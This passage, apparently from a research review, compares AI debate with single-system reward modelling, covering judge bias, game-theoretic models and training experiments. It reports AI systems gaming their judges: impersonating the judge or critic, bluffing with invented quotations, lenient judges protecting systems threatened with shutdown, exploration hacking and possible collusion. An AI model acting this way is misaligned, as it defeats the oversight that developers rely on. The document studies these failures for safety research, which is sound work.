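In 58 of 72 comparisons across all the judges and types of response, the judge became more lenient or didn't change. The researchers had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. Leniency helps the system under evaluation in all three cases, as you'd expect from a judge trying to help it. But such a judge should react most strongly to the threat of permanent shutdown, and DeepSeek-R1 reacted least to it. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained tendency to avoid conflict. A version of the prompt that mentioned the same stakes but said the verdicts wouldn't affect them would help settle this, since a judge that was still lenient would be reacting to the wording rather than the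 consequences. Reading the judge's reasoning can't replace this test, because a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

Newer judges are not clearly more stable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on five language-model judges from 2026. The median judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. A critic can also change how a judge works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that some judges summarise the critic's view instead of checking it.

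### People and AI models judging the same debates

If judges differ this much from one another, an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a person. Carro and colleagues compared the two using debates on 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Five versions of the experiment involved 507 people. In the basic debate and consultancy versions, each person judged a single exchange. The AI judges saw the same questions and made more than 75,000 decisions across all the experiments. The table shows their accuracy when they were not assigned a belief.

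| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant, equivalent to going from 38 to 53 correct answers in a group of 92. Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant.

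Much of the contrast probably comes from prior knowledge. The larger AI models seem to have had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little, while people started below chance. Assigning the AI judges beliefs, half of which were false, lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 52.3% to 50.8%. An AI judge that matches people's initial accuracy can therefore still respond differently to the arguments.

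The choice of judge can also change which protocol looks better. Human judges improved after debate but not after consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief became less accurate after either protocol, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. A researcher who used only Claude as the judge would see no advantage for debate. The human evidence for that advantage isn't conclusive, because final accuracy differed by only nine points between two fairly small groups.

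Researchers who want to use an AI judge in place of people should first compare the two on the same debates under the same protocol. They should check which mistakes the judges share as well as how many they make, because debaters in training will learn to exploit the AI judge's particular mistakes. Success with human judges is also weak evidence that training with an AI judge will work. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them, though they didn't directly vary this gap in ability. People in the basic version of the experiment also saw only one debate each, so they couldn't learn the debaters' habits. The experiment therefore measures people as fixed judges, and they might do better or worse if they could adapt.

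### Judges that learn during training

A judge that learned from one set of arguments may do badly when the debaters develop new ones. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, addresses this by training the judge on arguments from trained debaters. The researchers split the training videos in half, train a debater on each half, and have each debater argue about the half it didn't train on, so that the judge doesn't learn from a debater that has already trained on the same video. The judge also trains on some videos without any debate.

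Other methods keep updating the judge. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training provers to write convincing solutions and training a verifier to assess them. The solutions became easier to check, but the provers lost accuracy, which the researchers called a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids most of that loss by having one model solve the problem and separate "translator" models rewrite solutions for the verifier, either faithfully or to make a wrong answer look correct. On school mathematics problems, the new method scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while a method similar to Kirchner's scored 22.3%. The deceptive translator needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. The 2026 study didn't test whether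 people found the solutions easier to check.

A learning judge pursues whatever its training rewards. Correct verdicts are the ideal target, but developers often lack the right answers, and each training method has its own weaknesses:

- *Cooper* (2025) trains a reward model together with the system it scores, which worked better than a static reward. The method combines fixed rules with a learned model and still relies on other language models to update the judge, so their errors can reach it.
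- *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a judge to distinguish a system's chords from those in a dataset of real music. This rewards chords for sounding typical, which is not the same as being good.
- *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. If the verifier practises on pairs of wrong solutions, the model may start handing in empty ones, because they are easy to reject and the verifier earns a high reward for rejecting them. The researchers prevent this by requiring at least one correct solution in each pair.

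The last example shows that a judge can become more accurate because the work it judges has become worse. A rising accuracy score during joint training is therefore ambiguous unless developers also measure the quality of the work.

Training may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose a debater has two tricks and the judge can learn to guard against only one at a time. If each new judge trains only on the latest debates, the debater can switch tricks every round and always fool the judge. A judge that chose at random which trick to look for would catch half the attempts, but this training process never produces one. A judge that could learn both defences and trained on all past rounds would stop both tricks after two rounds. Even without a cycle, constantly updating the judge can keep changing the reward and destabilise training, as the music researchers found.

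The process can also drift towards bad behaviour while the judge scores every current answer correctly. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a reward model that developers keep retraining on a system's latest outputs. In the simplest version, the reward model minimises the average of

½(r − U)²

where r is its score for an output and U is the output's true value. The average covers only what the system currently produces.

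A small example shows how this can fail. Let x be the amount of detail in an answer and 2x − x² its true value, so the best amount is 1. The reward model can only learn a straight line, r = φx, and the system changes x a little at a time. Fitting the reward model to the true value of the current answers gives φ = 2 − x.

| Detail x | True value | Reward for each extra unit of detail, φ |
|---|---|---|
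| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The reward model gives the current answer exactly the right score in every row. But φ is still positive when x is 1, so the system keeps adding detail until its answers are worthless, and the process settles there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of a related outcome, in which the judge and the system adapt to each other and arrive at a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

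Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to the system treating its judge as fixed. In the example, it follows the slope φ = 2 − x and ignores the fact that adding detail will lower φ at the next retraining. That effect contributes −x, so the full slope is

(2 − x) − x = 2 − 2x

which is zero at the best amount of detail, x = 1. They add a penalty that approximates the missing term. It prevented the collapse in controlled tests and in training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In their small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value, as the straight line is here.

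This remedy relies on accurate feedback, because a system that anticipates retraining aims for whatever the feedback will reward. If human raters preferred too much detail and rated x = 1.5 highest, the corrected system would settle at 1.5.

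## Debate compared with single-agent reward modelling

An opponent adds less when the judge would do well without one. A judge who allows for what a lone system might be hiding therefore gains less from hearing the other side than a judge who takes that system at its word. The adviser game quantifies the difference.

### A second adviser

In that game, a claim is true with probability 0.6, and conclusive evidence about it exists with probability 0.8. The adviser, Alice, wants approval and can hide the evidence but not forge it. Debate adds Bob, who sees the same evidence and wants the judge to reject the claim.

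The naive fixed judge believes any evidence and approves the claim if nobody shows any. Bob therefore produces all the evidence that Alice would have hidden. The judge approves the 48% of claims that are true and have evidence, rejects the 32% that are false and have evidence, and approves the other 20%, which include the 12% that are true but unsupported. The accuracy is

0.48 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.92

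compared with 0.60 when Alice was alone.

A strategic judge can also reach 0.92, but the game has worse Nash equilibria. In one, the judge rejects the claim when both sides are silent, so Bob can win without showing anything. If he hides at least one-eighth of the unfavourable evidence, rejecting the claim remains the judge's best response to silence, and accuracy is 0.88. In another, the judge would approve even a disproven claim, so Bob never tries to disprove one, and accuracy is 0.60.

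The elimination argument from the one-adviser game rules out both, so each debater shows all the evidence that helps its case. Silence then means no evidence exists, so the claim is still 60% likely to be true and the judge approves it.

Debate therefore beats a single adviser by 0.32 if the judge is naive, but by only 0.04 if the judge is sceptical enough to reach 0.88 with Alice alone. The gap also depends on how often evidence exists:

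| Chance that evidence exists | Debate | One adviser, naive judge | One adviser, sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When evidence always exists, a sceptical judge doesn't need Bob, because Alice's silence gives her away.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this trade-off in 1986. When nobody can misreport information, a decision-maker as sceptical as the buyer in Milgrom's sales game needs to hear from only one interested party. A less sophisticated decision-maker can still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since each will reveal what the other would hide. The naive judge in a debate therefore doesn't have to know Alice's aim or how often evidence exists, and needs only a sensible guess for cases where neither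 side has evidence to show.

This works only if Bob reliably finds the unfavourable evidence. If he finds it a fraction r of the time, the naive judge's accuracy is 0.60 + 0.32r, which is 0.76 when he finds it half the time. If r is below seven-eighths, a sceptical judge who hears only Alice is more accurate than the naive judge who hears both.

### Fake evidence

Now suppose either side can fake evidence. A judge who compares a real item with a fake one picks the real one with probability d, which is at least 0.5. If both are fake, the judge picks one at random.

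A fixed judge who sides with whichever item looks more genuine, and believes any item that goes unanswered, gives both debaters a reason to show something every time. When real evidence exists, one side shows it, the other shows a fake, and the judge is right with probability d. When none exists, both sides show fakes and the judge is right half the time. The accuracy is

0.8d + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8d + 0.1

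When Alice is the only adviser, this judge still approves the claim if she is silent, so she needs no fakes and accuracy stays at 0.60. Debate is therefore worse than a single adviser when d is below 0.625.

A strategic judge can always ignore the evidence and approve everything, so the accuracy never falls below 0.60. That floor is the accuracy without any debate, the same level that Chen and colleagues derive for competitive debate at its worst. A strategic judge can also do better with Alice alone, by demanding evidence and rejecting whatever looks fake. If the judge classifies a single item correctly with probability d, the accuracy is

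0.48d + 0.12(1 − d) + 0.40d = 0.12 + 0.76d

The table gives the strategic judge's accuracy in the better equilibrium.

| d | Fixed judge, one adviser | Fixed judge, debate | Strategic judge, one adviser | Strategic judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a strategic judge, debate's lead over single-agent reward modelling is never more than 0.02. The lead could be larger in practice, because comparing two items may be easier than assessing one.

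### Accurate verdicts and better answers

The adviser game measures how often the judge is right about a given set of claims. Developers who train a system on the verdicts care more about whether the system's answers improve. If the judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability e, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the system's expected reward by a − e.

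Suppose a harsh critic has made the judge so suspicious that it approves right answers with probability a = 0.3 and wrong answers with probability e = 0.1. If 70% of answers are right, the judge's verdict is correct only 48% of the time. The system still has a reason to be right, because a right answer is three times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Now suppose a is 0.99, e is 0.97 and 90% of answers are right. The judge is correct 89% of the time, but the system gains almost nothing from being right, because that raises its chance of approval by only 2 percentage points.

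Early experiments with language models measured the judge's verdicts. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy, the one-sided alternative. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and that debaters could support their claims with certified quotations. These quotations were the judge's only access to the text, and they are close to the verifiable evidence of the first adviser game.

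A 2024 study that Kenton also led found that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where judges had the same information as the debaters. Neither study trained the debaters by reinforcement learning on the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters to win debates on questions about stories, but again measured the judge's accuracy. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would improve a system's own answers.

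### Training against a frozen judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, is the most direct comparison so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

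The researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for being correct. That run gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| One system, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| One system, rewarded for right answers | 77.3% |

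Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single system's. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. The single system's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising, whereas debate maintained its accuracy for many more training steps. Developers who lack the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training the single system.

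Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge approves TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones, giving an MCC of 0.61. If Alice then becomes so persuasive that the judge approves 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, her approval rate rises from 72% to 96%, but the MCC falls to 0.20.

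In the single-system runs, the MCC fell steadily. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's answers impersonated the judge or Bob, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the other tactics, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

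Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Its learning rate was a quarter as high, to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

### What the critic learned

Bob was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he received more reward whenever the judge doubted Alice. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

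Bob won early runs with ever longer critiques, so Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further he went over. They think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. The limits may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

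These runs show that a fixed judge can work well in debate, but only after the designers remove an exploit they know about.

Two further experiments show how hard it can be to convince a judge of the truth. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for labelling her solutions correctly, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could evidently recognise correct solutions, so the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

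The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The single system exploited this judge sooner. A critique slowed the decline in MCC, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. Without a rebuttal, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations of her own, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

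The weak judge with a rebuttal had a lower MCC than the normal judge without one, but the two declined at a similar rate and led to nearly the same accuracy. How fast a judge deteriorates may therefore matter more than its initial reliability. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

Training with rewards also overrode an instruction to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower. Training then raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without an opponent, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test because an instruction is easier to override than a deceptive habit from earlier training.

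### When the judge gets worse but the answers improve

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed solutions became more accurate in every run. Debate ranked between the single system rewarded by the judge and the one rewarded for right answers, the same order as in the DeepMind study.

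The judge, however, rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The solutions could still improve because the judge was more likely to accept a correct one than a wrong one, even though it usually rejected both.

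The results of the two experiments agree on the accuracy of the answers but differ on what happened to the judge, and there are several possible reasons. One is the length of the critiques. DeepMind's early runs had failed in much the same way before the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, whereas Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or 500 to 600 words.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find but is still rewarded only for persuading the judge that something is wrong, so its main way to win is to bluff.

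Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bob had the last word in DeepMind's main experiment too. Wells and colleagues also used only one random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

A repeat of the experiment used a judge as capable as the debaters. This judge's verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, and debate no longer had a clear lead over the single system. As in the adviser game, an opponent has little to correct when the judge makes few mistakes.

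### Does the opponent need training?

The theory of debate assumes that both sides are trying to win. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould et al., Arcadia Alignment, 2026) examines how much the critic's side contributes. The study imitated training by selecting from a pool of existing answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be right after each critique.

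In best-of-n selection, the researchers draw n solutions at random and keep the one that the judge scores highest. If N solutions are in the pool and k is a solution's rank from the bottom, its chance of selection is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With n = 10 and N = 50, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% in a random draw. The critic's side favours critiques that lower the score. Each side has its own n, so the researchers can increase the selection pressure on one without changing it on the other.

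On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. With an ordinary critic, accuracy rose instead. Selecting the most damaging critiques gave no significant further gain. The pattern was the same for visual puzzles and for formal proofs in the language Lean, except that on the puzzles, selecting solutions helped even without a critic.

In one programming problem, the proposed solution used a formula for the expected number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right after reading a weak critique, which contained several small test cases and the conclusion that the formula happened to match them all. A stronger critique included the case of a centre with two branches of one step each, where the formula gave 6 but the true value was 4. With this critique, the judge's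 estimate fell to zero.

The correct value is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The formula and the critic's figure were both wrong, but the judge believed the critic and reached the right verdict.

The finding that an ordinary critic is enough conflicts with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training a single system. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice. The difference between selection and training may explain the conflict. Selection picks from answers that Sonnet already writes, one problem at a time, whereas a system in training can learn a tactic that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge.

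Another DeepMind result supports this explanation. Rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to unseen ones better than rewards based on right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic could therefore be enough at first but fail once Alice learns to beat it. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that optimising the critic may help only after the other side has begun to exploit the debate. Neither study settles the question, and Arcadia's experiment had 28 problems and too much sampling noise to detect a small benefit.

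### When a second opinion helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate, in which a critic was free to agree with the solution, with consultancy, in which the system that wrote the solution also defended it. They did not train any models, but measured how well judges labelled solutions as right or wrong. Their score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

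The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
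| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate reduced approvals of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in the first three pairings. The other two changes were not significant. With a simpler prompt, the reduction for the larger Qwen pair was smaller, at 7.3 points, but still significant.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique. These two conditions resemble r and d in the adviser game, where Bob has to find something the judge would have missed and the judge has to be able to tell a real objection from a false one. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the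 experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

A later update casts doubt on how carefully the successful judges were checking. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems, and debate now helped in five of eight pairings. They also measured the judges' recall, the share of a given kind of solution that a judge labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right. The critic may also have been wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain part of the gap in recall.

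A reader of the update objected that this was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agree that their critic is not adversarial. Their results show how much an independent second opinion can help when no one has an incentive to mislead the judge. In the DeepMind study, Bob began as an honest broker but stopped conceding once his reward depended on the verdict. A judge that simply trusts a helpful critic could do well in Elasky and colleagues' experiment but badly in DeepMind's.

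This may also explain why the studies disagree about rebuttals. In the experiments with an honest critic, rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so there were few false accusations to rebut. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, so it had to attack correct solutions too, and rebuttals improved accuracy on code and puzzles. On Lean proofs, a rebuttal made the judge more favourable but lowered accuracy. The judge had to read a proof and decide whether it would pass the computer's check, and Alice's defence of a broken proof may have been as convincing as her defence of a sound one.

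### What a safety case needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
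- Playing the game well means giving correct answers almost all the time.
- The agent's error rate won't rise during use, because debate training continues.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster in that setting.

The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous process, M, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule at the end of every branch. Debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers without running M in full. This is useful only if M is mostly right, which requires that people make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them and that the simulation adds few of its own.

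A judge's systematic errors matter more than its random ones. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. A true answer still wins 90% of the time on every question, so training favours the truth. If the judge is instead always wrong on a particular tenth of questions and right on the rest, its overall accuracy is the same, but training teaches the agent to give wrong answers to that tenth.

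Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, and checking for known biases on other questions. They acknowledge that the measurements may not carry over to other subjects, that the checks can miss unknown biases, and that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The simulated judge could also collude with the agent, but it doesn't need superhuman ability, so the developer might be able to show that it is incapable of colluding. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, even though they exclude questions that involve value judgements.

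The sketch treats the judge as fixed and requires a limit on its errors, but the judge doesn't have to anticipate the debaters' tactics. Trained debaters, however, influence which questions reach the judge and how those questions are worded. Trial debates with untrained systems may therefore miss the errors that matter. DeepMind's judge favoured long critiques, which became a serious problem only when Bob learned to write them. A convincing trial would need debaters who had already trained against the same judge.

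The first claim also depends on the judge, though less directly. An agent might avoid high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters haven't done this, but they warn that more exploration may not help if the reward is bad. One test they propose is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice and see whether her reward drops. If it doesn't, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back. But if Bob can exploit the judge, her reward could drop even if she had been honest and done her best.
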